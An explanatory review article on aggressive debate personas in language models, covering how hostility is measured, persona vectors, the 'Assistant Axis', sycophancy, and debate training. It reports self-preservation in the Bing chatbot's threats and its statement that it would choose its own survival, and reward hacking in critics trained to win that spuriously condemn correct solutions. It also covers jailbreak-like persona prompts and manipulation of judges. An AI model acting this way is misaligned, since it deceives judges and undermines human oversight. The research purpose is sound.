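# Aggressive and adversarial debate personas in language models and their effect on argument quality

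## What is an aggressive debate persona, and how is its effect measured?

An aggressive debate persona is a combative character that a language model maintains while it argues. A persona is the consistent mix of tone, attitudes and habits of argument in the model's text. A model with an aggressive persona may refuse to concede, scorn its opponent, use emphatic language or allege mistakes that its opponent did not make. A user or developer may ask for this character, or it may emerge because developers trained the model to win. It matters mostly because researchers hope to use debates between models to check answers that people cannot easily check themselves, and a debater that wins by bluster would make that check unreliable.

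Models debate in three settings. In the first, two debaters defend different answers to the same question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, on the assumption that false claims are harder to defend than to refute. In the second, called multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and criticism over some rounds to reach a better joint answer. In the third, a model argues directly with a person. For example, de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 38 debates between a person and a model, on subjects from the merits of cats and dogs to the legalisation of cannabis in the UK, along with 13 debates between two models. Success means winning the judge's verdict in the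 first setting, reaching a correct joint answer in the second and changing the person's mind in the third, so a finding about hostility in one setting needs to be tested again before anyone applies it to another.

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to respond to. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, and developers usually assign personas there. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's answers receives a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This can make a critic emphatic even though nobody asked for it. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares other models' outputs in place of a person.

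### Four layers of "aggressive"

The word "aggressive" can mean an assigned opposing side, a refusal to yield, a hostile tone or a false attack. An invented example helps distinguish them. A shop takes 20% off an £80 jacket, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The proposer, the debater who offers an answer, adds the discounts to get 30%, subtracts 30% of £80 (£24) and answers £56. The right answer is £57.60, because the first discount lowers the price to £64 and the second takes off 10% of that, £6.40. The critic, the debater who argues against the answer, could respond in any of these ways.

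| Layer | What the critic writes | What differs from a neutral correction |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned opposing side | "The second discount applies to £64, not to £80. It is worth £6.40, so the price is £57.60." | Nothing, as long as the answer really is wrong |
| Refusal to yield | After the proposer has corrected the answer to £57.60: "The answer is still wrong. My objection stands." | Content: the critic now disputes a right answer |
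| Hostile tone | "This is embarrassing. The second discount applies to £64, not to £80! It is worth £6.40, so the price is £57.60. A child could see it." | Manner |
| False attack | "The second discount applies to £64. There is also an earlier slip, since 20% of £80 is £18." | Content: the critic alleges a flaw that does not exist |

An assigned side is an instruction, and it may not show in the text. Here the instruction to oppose coincides with the truth. If the proposer had answered £57.60 from the start, the same instruction would have pushed the critic to invent something. Researchers can limit that pressure. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) assigned each of two debaters a suspect in a detective story and told both not to invent facts. One of the two suspects was innocent, so one debater argued for a false conclusion from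 true evidence, in an ordinary tone.

Refusal to yield only becomes visible over several turns, and it is not always a fault. The critic would have been right to persist if the proposer had stuck to £56. A model can also refuse to yield without being given a hostile persona. De Wynter and Yuan gave GPT-4 Turbo formal debate rules that listed each side's allowed moves, such as asserting, questioning, challenging and withdrawing a claim. In early trials the model challenged its opponent too much and sometimes questioned every statement point by point. The rules had too few provisions for conceding, so the researchers added some and limited the number of questions.

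The hostile version in the table gives the same reasons as the neutral one. The label "manner" simplifies slightly, because "a child could see it" is a claim about the proposer's competence, and a strict logician would call it an attack on the person. For measurement, it makes sense to count scorn as manner when it gives no reason for or against the answer, and as content when it does ("this debater has got every sum wrong so far").

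The false attack is the second most polite entry in the table. When the target is a correct answer, a false attack is a spurious critique, which can do damage even when worded courteously. Studies that score "aggressiveness" from vocabulary alone will therefore group accurate critics with dishonest ones if both are scornful, and miss dishonest critics who are courteous.

### Four outcomes

The effects also need careful definition. Persuasiveness is how often, or how far, an argument changes the view of its judge or audience. In the example, it is the share of readers who abandon £56 after the critic has spoken. Argument quality is how well reasoned, supported and relevant people or models rate the argument to be. Honesty is whether a debater's assertions match the answers it gives to the same questions outside the debate. A critic that writes "20% of £80 is £18" is dishonest if it would answer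 £16 when asked outside the debate, but only mistaken if it would still answer £18. Correctness is whether the judge or the group ends up with the right answer, £57.60.

A model can gain influence over people's decisions without making those decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The style made no detectable difference to how often people were right (p = 0.44), but it did affect how often they followed the model (p = 0.03). Explanations raised reliance both when the prediction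 was correct and when it was wrong. The study had no opposing debater and did not measure honesty, so it offers little evidence about debate itself.

Persuasiveness and rated quality also differ. De Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators award points to each argument in their debates and separately name a winner. The side with more points won only 73% of the debates. For the study's four LLM judges, points and verdicts agreed only 55% of the time on average.

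Measured persuasion also depends on who judges it. People who argued against plain ChatGPT thought they had won half of their debates, and those who argued against the rule-following GPT-4 Turbo thought they had won 40%. The annotators reversed that order, giving the human side 30% of the ChatGPT debates and 44% of the GPT-4 Turbo debates. The reversal could easily be chance, since there were only ten ChatGPT debates, but it is a good reason to check whether a persuasion figure comes from the opponent, the audience or a judge.

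### What counts as a good argument

Most computational work on argument quality uses a scheme from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). The scheme has three main dimensions and draws on logic, rhetoric and the theory of discussion.

An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. Argumentation is effective if it persuades its target audience or strengthens existing agreement. It is reasonable if it helps settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes rebutting foreseeable counter-arguments. The proposer's argument for £56 fails on cogency because adding the two percentages doesn't sufficiently support the conclusion. A critic who ignored the proposer's correction would fail on reasonableness.

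These are divided into eleven finer dimensions, and hostility affects several of them at once. Appropriateness measures whether the language suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion. Credibility measures whether the author seems worth believing, and emotional appeal measures whether the feelings the text evokes make the audience more open to it. Global acceptability, a part of reasonableness, covers how the author states the arguments as well as the arguments themselves. With readers who enjoy a fight, a scornful critic could therefore gain on emotional appeal and lose on appropriateness, while cogency stays the same because the premises haven't changed. A single overall score hides these differences by combining them.

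Tone matters to people rating arguments, but less than reasoning does. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score short texts from debate websites on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3, and analysed the 304 texts that all three regarded as arguments. Overall quality correlated strongly with cogency (.84), effectiveness (.81) and reasonableness (.86), but much less with appropriateness (.42). *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) reports a similarly modest rank correlation of .30 between its measure of inappropriateness and overall quality.

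In the 2017 figures, appropriateness correlated at .54 with the acceptability of the premises, which is supposed to be separate from style. People who write rudely may also choose poor premises, or raters who dislike the tone may mark the premises down too. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, so a low cogency score for a hostile model doesn't prove that its reasoning is bad.

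Later papers have continued to use the scheme. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) applied it to 5,285 arguments from three kinds of real-world writing, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare pairs of arguments on the same three dimensions. The 2026 paper defines appropriateness as how well the tone and language fit the topic.

### Why raters disagree

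Raters agree only moderately on argument quality, and some of their least consistent judgments are on the dimensions that a hostile tone should affect, such as appropriateness and emotional appeal. In the 2017 study, the two annotators who agreed most reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure was .36 for appropriateness and .26 for emotional appeal. All three annotators gave the same appropriateness score to only 17% of the texts.

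The usual explanation for disagreement between raters is that they differ as people. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists social background, life experience, personality and values as causes, and notes that raters disagree even about logical form. Jin, Bao and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a scoring system in *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment*. Their model proposes several kinds of rater suited to the argument (these personas are simulated readers, not debaters), lists the strengths and weaknesses each would see, scores the argument from each point of view and averages the scores. In their example, the argument is that people have a right to decide what they put in their bodies, so a ban on marijuana violates that right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated legal scholar scored it 0.80, the sociologist 0.78, the public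 health expert 0.75 and the economist 0.71. The legal scholar credited the principle of autonomy, while the health expert faulted the argument for not mentioning mental health. The average, 0.763, was close to the human annotators' 0.755, while a conventional single-score system gave 0.815.

Averaging over imagined readers consistently helped, but the gain was small. On the larger of two datasets, the correlation with human scores was 0.64 with several personas and 0.62 without them. The evidence about disagreement is indirect because the datasets contain no profiles of the annotators. Jin and colleagues therefore trained every persona towards the same average score and could not check whether real economists rate arguments as the simulated one does. These datasets define "quality" as the share of annotators, weighted by their reliability, who would recommend the argument to others. An aggressive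 argument that half of the raters love and half hate could therefore score the same as a dull one that leaves them all undecided.

Annotators agree much more on concrete questions about the text, refined after a trial round, than on who won the debate. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators reached .86 on a different agreement measure (weighted Cohen's kappa) for questions such as whether a debater gave reasons and whether the reasons were relevant, but .41 on who had won. This suggests asking raters of hostile debates about premises and tone in separate questions, and treating answers to "which was better?" with some caution.

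### What else moves a judge

If a model wins more debates with an aggressive persona than without one, hostility is only one possible explanation, because aggressive text usually differs from calm text in several other ways.

Length is the most obvious confound. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced texts of substantially different lengths, and some judges prefer longer texts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this preference with pairs of answers that deserved a tie because one was only a padded version of the other. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so 0 means no preference. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text at −0.12. Formatting had a larger effect.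 Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, lists and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76, whereas two human annotators on a sample of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time. If an emphatic persona also uses bold type, an LLM judge may favour its answers because of the formatting. These results come from one independent researcher, who used sets of 50 to 100 pairs and models that already have successors, so the exact scores will become outdated. The finding that judges differ will probably last longer.

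Expressed confidence is harder to remove, because a hostile debater seldom hedges. "A child could see it" conveys certainty as well as contempt. Marusich and colleagues had a similar problem. Their explanations had similar average word counts in every style, but the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and they acknowledge that they had not varied persuasiveness alone. An experiment on tone needs to compare the hostile text with a calm one that is just as certain, such as "the price is £57.60, without any doubt".

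Speaking order can affect a verdict as much as anything a debater writes. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of that gap may come from differences between the stories, because there were only four, and the true side always spoke first in the same two and second in the other two. The evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Soumik found that they had almost no preference for the first of two identical answers, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used GPT-4o to judge claims about Covid and climate, found that the order of speakers in a full debate affected the model's verdicts.

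Liu and colleagues mainly studied how a debater can exploit the judge's own biases, which doesn't require hostility. They took a plain six-turn debate about each story and rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal with a single tactic: anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, slipping in logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or adding length. For each tactic, the side accusing the real culprit used it in some debates and the other side used it in others. This made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit. Together, the tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant alone.

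The 8.6-point figure should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had shifted at least one of six LLM judges and had pushed none the other way. This means they tested tactics already selected for working. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to object to the jargon or point out the fallacy. Nobody in these debates was rude, and the study varied neither hostile tone nor expressed confidence. Judges who could say afterwards which side had used a tactic had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Open hostility might therefore work differently, since scorn is easier to spot than anchoring and judges may discount it more.

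Replacing human judges with an LLM changes the biases but doesn't remove them. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, people called 24% a draw and otherwise split almost evenly between the two sides. GPT-4o called 2% a draw, and the LLM judges on average picked the second debater, which was always a model, in 62% of debates. A study of tone that relies on one LLM judge therefore measures how tone affects that judge's verdicts.

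### A test that separates tone from content

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of an aggressive tone is to add it to a set of arguments, then remove it, and compare the win rates. The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher writes arguments in neutral prose and tests them in debates against a fixed opponent, with each side correct in half of the debates and speaking first in half. The neutral arguments win 50% of the debates. A model then rewrites the same arguments aggressively, and they win 58%. Finally, the researcher has the aggressive versions rewritten in neutral prose, keeping every claim and removing only the scorn, and they win 51%.

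The total gain of 8 points now splits in two:

58 − 50 = (58 − 51) + (51 − 50) = 7 + 1

Removing the hostile tone lowers the win rate by 7 points, so by this test tone accounts for 7 of the 8 points. The remaining point comes from other changes the model made when it wrote aggressively. These may include dropping a concession or adding an accusation, both of which the neutral rewrite preserves. If the rewritten arguments had won 57%, the test would have indicated that the aggressive persona wins because of what it argues and that its tone hardly matters.

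Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. With 400 independent verdicts on each version, the 95% margin around the 7-point difference is about plus or minus 6.9 points, which barely excludes zero. The 1-point remainder would be indistinguishable from zero. Testing both versions on the same questions with the same judges narrows the margin somewhat, but a study with a few dozen debates is too small to make this split.

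Rewriting also introduces a problem, because a language model told to change only one feature of a text changes others too. When GPT-4o is asked to turn a negative film review positive, it nearly always corrects the typing errors as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of sentiment and spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE* for reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They rewrite the text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the side effect cancels out.

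For the debate test, that means turning the neutral rewrites back into aggressive prose. If these twice-rewritten arguments win 56%, the effect of tone is 56 − 51 = 5 points. The other 2 of the original 7 points came from the rewriter, which may have tidied or shortened the text. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature under study. The first condition may not hold for hostility, because a model that makes a text nastier may invent an accusation, while a model that makes it milder may delete one. Researchers therefore still have to list the claims in each version and check that they match.

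A win rate, even a well-controlled one, does not show whether judges have become more accurate. If the aggressive debater wins 58% of the time whichever answer it defends, judges are right in 58% of the debates where it defends the true answer and 42% of those where it defends the false one, an average of 50%, the same as before. If it wins 64% of the time with the true answer and 52% with the false one, its overall win rate is still 58%, but judges are now right 64% and 48% of the time, an average of 56%. Hostility only distorts judgments in the first case, while in the second it somehow helps the true answer more than the false one. An experimenter who gave the aggressive persona only to the debater with the correct answer would report a gain in accuracy in both cases.

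The test measures the effect of hostile tone well and that of false attacks adequately, since an invented flaw survives the rewrite and is counted in the content share. It cannot measure the effect of refusing to concede, because that refusal can lead the opponent to answer differently, repeat itself or give up. Rewording the finished transcript cannot show how the debate would otherwise have gone, so researchers have to run it again with a debater that is willing to concede.

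## Why does a model adopt a combative role, or fail to keep it?

A language model can write like a combative debater because it learned from text by combative people, among many others, and a prompt can make that kind of speaker the most likely to come next. The model may not keep up the role, because later training favours a cooperative assistant and because the opponent's words in a debate become part of the text the model is continuing.

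### How a prompt produces a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. They start from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of human writing. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

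A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A developer makes a chatbot by placing a description of a character, usually with some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. The most likely continuation is then what someone who fits the description would write.

The critic in the discounted jacket example might have the system prompt "You are a ruthless debating champion who never gives ground." The proposer has answered £56, and the critic's reply so far is "Your answer is". The probability that the next word is "embarrassing" might be 0.1% with an ordinary assistant prompt and 5% with the debating prompt (both numbers are invented). If the program picks that word, the rest of the reply has to be plausible for someone who has just written it, so more scorn becomes more likely. An irritated answer from the proposer would probably have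 the same effect.

A combative persona prompt can fit many characters, from a barrister who takes an argument apart with its own figures to a radio host who shouts. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model keeps a range of possible characters, which they call a superposition, and that the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A single debate transcript is therefore weak evidence about a persona prompt, because the next run may produce a different character.

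Regenerating replies could also help to classify false attacks. Suppose the critic alleges that 20% of £80 is £18. If it alleges a different error each time someone reruns the turn, the model is making things up. If it gives £18 every time, it may be mistaken or dishonest. Asking again in other contexts can show which, because a deceptive character has to fit its falsehoods to what each listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues propose these tests for false statements in general and did not run them on debates.

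The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4, is the best-known one to turn hostile without its developer intending it. Shanahan and colleagues, citing Kevin Roose's article in the New York Times and Simon Willison's weblog, list threats to blackmail a user, declarations of love and existential complaints. The chatbot also reportedly told a user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues attribute such responses to the training text, which contains many stories about machines that attack people to protect themselves, and say that a user can lead a chatbot into such a story deliberately or by accident.

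That explanation fits the reports, but Shanahan and colleagues didn't rerun the conversations without the cues, so the case illustrates their account without testing it. The reports also describe threats, which are fairly different from refusing to concede a point in a debate. Training may have contributed too. Shanahan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some kinds of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express a stronger desire for self-preservation. Shanahan and colleagues' account is mainly about base models, and they leave open how well it holds after such training.

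### Measuring a trait inside the network

Researchers can also look for a persona in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method, persona vectors, for doing this in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train chatbots, describes a persona vector as the difference between two averages.

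Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the method on 240 traits, and the template they followed happens to have impoliteness as its example. A second model writes five pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model under study to be impolite or harsh, the other telling it to stay polite and respectful. The model answers the same questions under both, and an LLM judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researchers keep the pairs that produced a clear difference, average the activations in each group and subtract:

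v = average activation (impolite answers) − average activation (polite answers)

In steering, researchers add a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes, which should make the text ruder, or subtract it, which should make the text politer. They can also track the trait as the model writes by measuring how far its activations point along v, without changing them.

The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. If the impolite answers are also shorter and more certain, v encodes brevity and certainty as well as rudeness.

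*PERSONA* (2026) applies the method to the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists most often measure, with one vector for each end of each trait. For agreeableness, the two ends are compassionate and self-interested. Self-interest doesn't quite match any meaning of "aggressive" in a debate, because a self-interested character may be civil and may concede when that serves its interests.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. In some contexts, such as customer service, the model's personality was hard to change with either method. A persona instruction that works in a debate may therefore fail in a different application built on the same model.

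### The Assistant Axis

Developers usually give a base model further training, called post-training, on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, so that it answers as a helpful assistant by default. Lu and colleagues asked where that assistant lies among the characters a model can play, and how firmly post-training keeps the model in that role.

The researchers studied three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and gave 1,200 answers per role by answering 240 questions under five differently worded prompts. The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the roles differed most.

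The main difference between roles was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, lay almost at the reviewers' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of those ordinary answers minus the average across all the fully played roles. A high reading on this axis means the model is close to its default character.

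Several occupations that involve criticism, including reviewer and examiner, were close to the assistant, and lawyer was among the 50 nearest roles. The traits least like Llama's default character included petty, sarcastic and irreverent. This suggests that a model can argue an assigned side while staying close to its usual character, but that a scornful tone moves it further away. Llama's traits varied mainly from agreeable to antagonistic, so hostility may be close to the opposite of that model's default.

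Some of this structure seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the sentence "I would describe myself as", the models more often wrote words such as friendly, kind and helpful. The main directions along which roles differ were also very similar in Gemma's base and finished versions. In that comparison, the base model only read answers the finished model had written, so the result shows that it represents the differences between characters, but not that it could play them as well as the finished model.

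Post-training ties the model only loosely to the assistant end. When prompts assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end substantially reduced the rate of harmful answers.

### Which conversations move a model, and which do not

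Lu and colleagues next tested whether ordinary conversation could move a model away from the assistant end without any instruction to play a role. Three other models acted as simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. Each pairing had 100 conversations on each subject. All three tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

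Debate was not one of the four subjects, so applying the result to debaters is an inference, and it could go either way. Models stayed near the assistant when asked for technical explanations or edits to a text, and a debate over a sum consists largely of technical explanation. They moved away when asked to write in a particular voice, which is also what a combative persona prompt asks for. One of the messages that caused drift was openly confrontational, accusing the model of "still hedging". But it was also about the model's own nature, so we can't tell whether the confrontation or the subject caused the drift.

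The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position. The message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last answer. If debates work in the same way, an opponent who asks calm, technical questions could draw a combative debater back towards its default. Something similar happened in one case study, in which Qwen was prompted to play a broker of inside information and readily gave unethical advice. After several turns of ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

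A role's distance from the assistant is a poor measure of its aggression. When Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role and then asked harmful questions, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, the correlation between distance and harmful answers was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Researchers would track hostility in a debate better by measuring a vector for hostility itself. The sample of models was also limited, since none was a frontier model or produced a chain of reasoning before answering.

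### The pull towards agreement

Many models give way in debates even though nobody has asked them to agree. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, debate 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The debates had a neutral moderator. One copy played an evidence-driven analyst whose stated incentive was truth, and the other played a values-focused ethicist whose stated incentive was persuasion. Reza measured agreement by converting each debater's final position into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculating how similar the two were. On this measure, where identical embeddings score 1, the average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

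Embeddings reflect the subject of a text as well as its position, so "cannabis should be legal" and "cannabis should stay illegal" would score as fairly similar, and a figure of 88% does not mean that the debaters agreed on 88% of the issues. The gain from four more rounds is also small next to the spread between debates (a standard deviation of about 0.08). Both personas were polite, so the experiment doesn't test whether a hostile one would keep its position.

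Reza's second experiment came closer to that. Two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, played contrarian debaters on 100 topics for five rounds. Under the neutral moderator, their final positions were much more scattered than in the first experiment, and many debates ended in low agreement. A moderator told to build consensus brought the positions closer together, while the debaters' self-reported confidence stayed the same. The contrarian prompt may well have reduced convergence, but Reza also changed the model and the number of rounds, so the comparison can't establish that. The moderator's effect is clearer because both groups of contrarian debates used the same model.

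One likely cause of convergence is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is talking to. Researchers generally trace it to post-training on human feedback. Group pressure could also contribute. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that models working in groups on reasoning problems conform to the others' answers. How much they conform depends on the model, the length of the interaction and the size of the majority. Strengthening the models' personas reduced conformity somewhat, as did having them reflect on their answers.

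Older work shows that models can abandon their position during a discussion. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo national identities and put them in groups of five to discuss questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each model answered privately before and after the discussion. Of the models that began as the only dissenter in a debating group, 46% changed their private answer afterwards, and 88% of those moved to the group's answer. Some models changed position after learning who the other participants were, before anyone else had contributed.

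Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the model processes the other participants' opinions simply as more text in its prompt, which fits the role-play account. Those opinions would make similar ones likelier in proportion to how often they appear, and may outweigh the short persona description at the start. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues reported a related effect they called attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to its system prompt as a conversation grows, and the persona fades within a few turns.

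Most of the results in Baltaji and colleagues' study suggest that instructions to debate make personas more stable. The opposite claim appears in its abstract, and later papers that repeat the claim usually cite this study. In collaborative discussions, a model presented itself as having the wrong nationality in about one of every 200 messages. In debates the rate was 0.018%, or about one in 5,500 (elsewhere the paper gives it as one in 2,000). After a debate, 1.1% of private answers matched nothing any participant had previously said, compared with 1.64% after a collaboration. The models that opened the discussion also changed position less often in debates.

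The figures for lasting changes of opinion are mixed. Lone dissenters kept their original answer 54% of the time after a debate and 49% after a collaboration, a difference that could be chance with roughly 225 dissenters in each condition. In groups where all five models had started with different answers, debaters kept theirs slightly less often than collaborators. Debaters had instructions to defend their perspective and keep their persona, so it would be odd if debating had made personas much less stable. The instructions also called for respectful discourse, so the experiment never tested a hostile persona. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

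### Personas that never form

An adversarial persona can also fail before anyone puts pressure on it. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played every member of an assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half the sessions also included the "Hegemon", an authoritarian antagonist with access to three texts on authoritarian constitutionalism.

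How often the Hegemon voted against provisions depended on which model played it. It voted against 94% of provisions when played by Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air, but for every provision in every session when played by Mistral Small 3.2 or by Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer. Across all six model families, it voted against about a quarter of provisions.

Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the Mistral and Elephant Hegemons' persona failed from the start and did not give way under social pressure. Each character wrote its first proposals without seeing anyone else's, so it had no opponent to flatter or majority to join, yet these two Hegemons' proposals already looked like those of the cooperative characters.

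Mistral and Elephant may be reluctant to oppose anything, in any role. Their libertarians also rarely dissented. Mistral's voted against 3% of provisions and Elephant's against none, while Gemini's voted against 37%. A libertarian is not a villain, so a refusal to play unpleasant characters can't be the whole explanation. Elephant had only two sessions with a Hegemon, so the evidence for it is weak. Votes also measure opposition rather than tone, so even the Z-AI Hegemon may have been entirely courteous.

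Anyone who tests an aggressive debater should therefore check that it was aggressive, because an experimenter who looks only at the final text could conclude that the persona was harmless when it was actually absent. In the constitutional sessions, adding the Hegemon had no detectable effect on the themes of the final text. For Mistral and Elephant, that was partly because the assembly contained no real opponent. For the other models, the voting rules are a likelier reason, since a single member could not defeat a provision under majority rule.

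### Separating the role from the model

Some of what looks like a persona may be the model's ordinary style in a long exchange. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model arguing for a statement and the other against it. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies drifted towards a region of embedding space typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when they assigned no sides and called both models "discussants", so adversarial role-play can't be the only cause.

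It is less certain how distinct these regions are. Ko and Geiping score each model by dividing the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own replies. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance already includes both models' spreads, so the score exceeds 1 even when the two models' replies are centered on the same point, and would be 2 if their spreads were equal. The published scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and several are below 2. The pattern returned when the researchers repeated some of the debates with different random seeds, which is better evidence of separation.

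Some models also influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. How well a model keeps a combative persona could therefore depend on its opponent, so a fair test would compare the same model with and without the persona, against several opponents.

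It is unclear why some models resist a combative role. Post-training may have made them too agreeable, they may be poor at following any persona instructions, or the prompt may have been too weak. Ricaud and Galushko compared model families, which can't separate these explanations because the families differ in size, training data and post-training. Comparing versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training, using several wordings of the persona, would help. It could also show when combativeness comes from training rewards that override the prompted role.

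Lu and colleagues developed a technique, activation capping, that could test whether leaving the assistant character causes hostile debating or merely accompanies it. The technique intervenes only when a model's reading on the Assistant Axis falls below a chosen minimum, and raises it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. When capped, Qwen still took on assigned roles, but it refused harmful requests or redirected them towards ethical alternatives. If researchers capped a debater with an aggressive prompt and it kept arguing its side but dropped the scorn and the invented flaws, that would be good evidence that those habits depend on leaving the assistant character. If it stayed just as hostile, something else would have to explain the hostility.

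## Can training to win debates make a model aggressive?

Training a model to win debates can make it combative without any persona prompt, even when it is told to be honest. In two experiments from 2026, critics rewarded for persuading a judge learned to attack correct answers in harsh or emphatic language.

Both experiments used the same basic game. A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a language model judge decides whether to accept it. The reward is constant-sum, so the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. Training changes the debaters but not the judge. The critic's reward comes almost entirely from the judge's decision, so a false objection earns as much as an equally convincing true one.

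### Harsh critiques of correct answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an openly available model, on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than the debaters, in some runs and the Qwen model before debate training in others. In the shorter debate format, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. In the longer one, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final reply. For comparison, the researchers also trained proposers with no opponent, either on the judge's verdicts (consultancy) or on an answer key.

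With the Llama judge and the longer format, the verdicts became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, repeatedly calling the work incomplete and short of a full proof. This criticism is spurious when the final answer is right, because a solution can reach the answer to a MATH question without proving every step. In the jacket example, such a critic would respond to the correct price of £57.60 by declaring the solution unacceptable because the proposer had never proved the order of the discounts.

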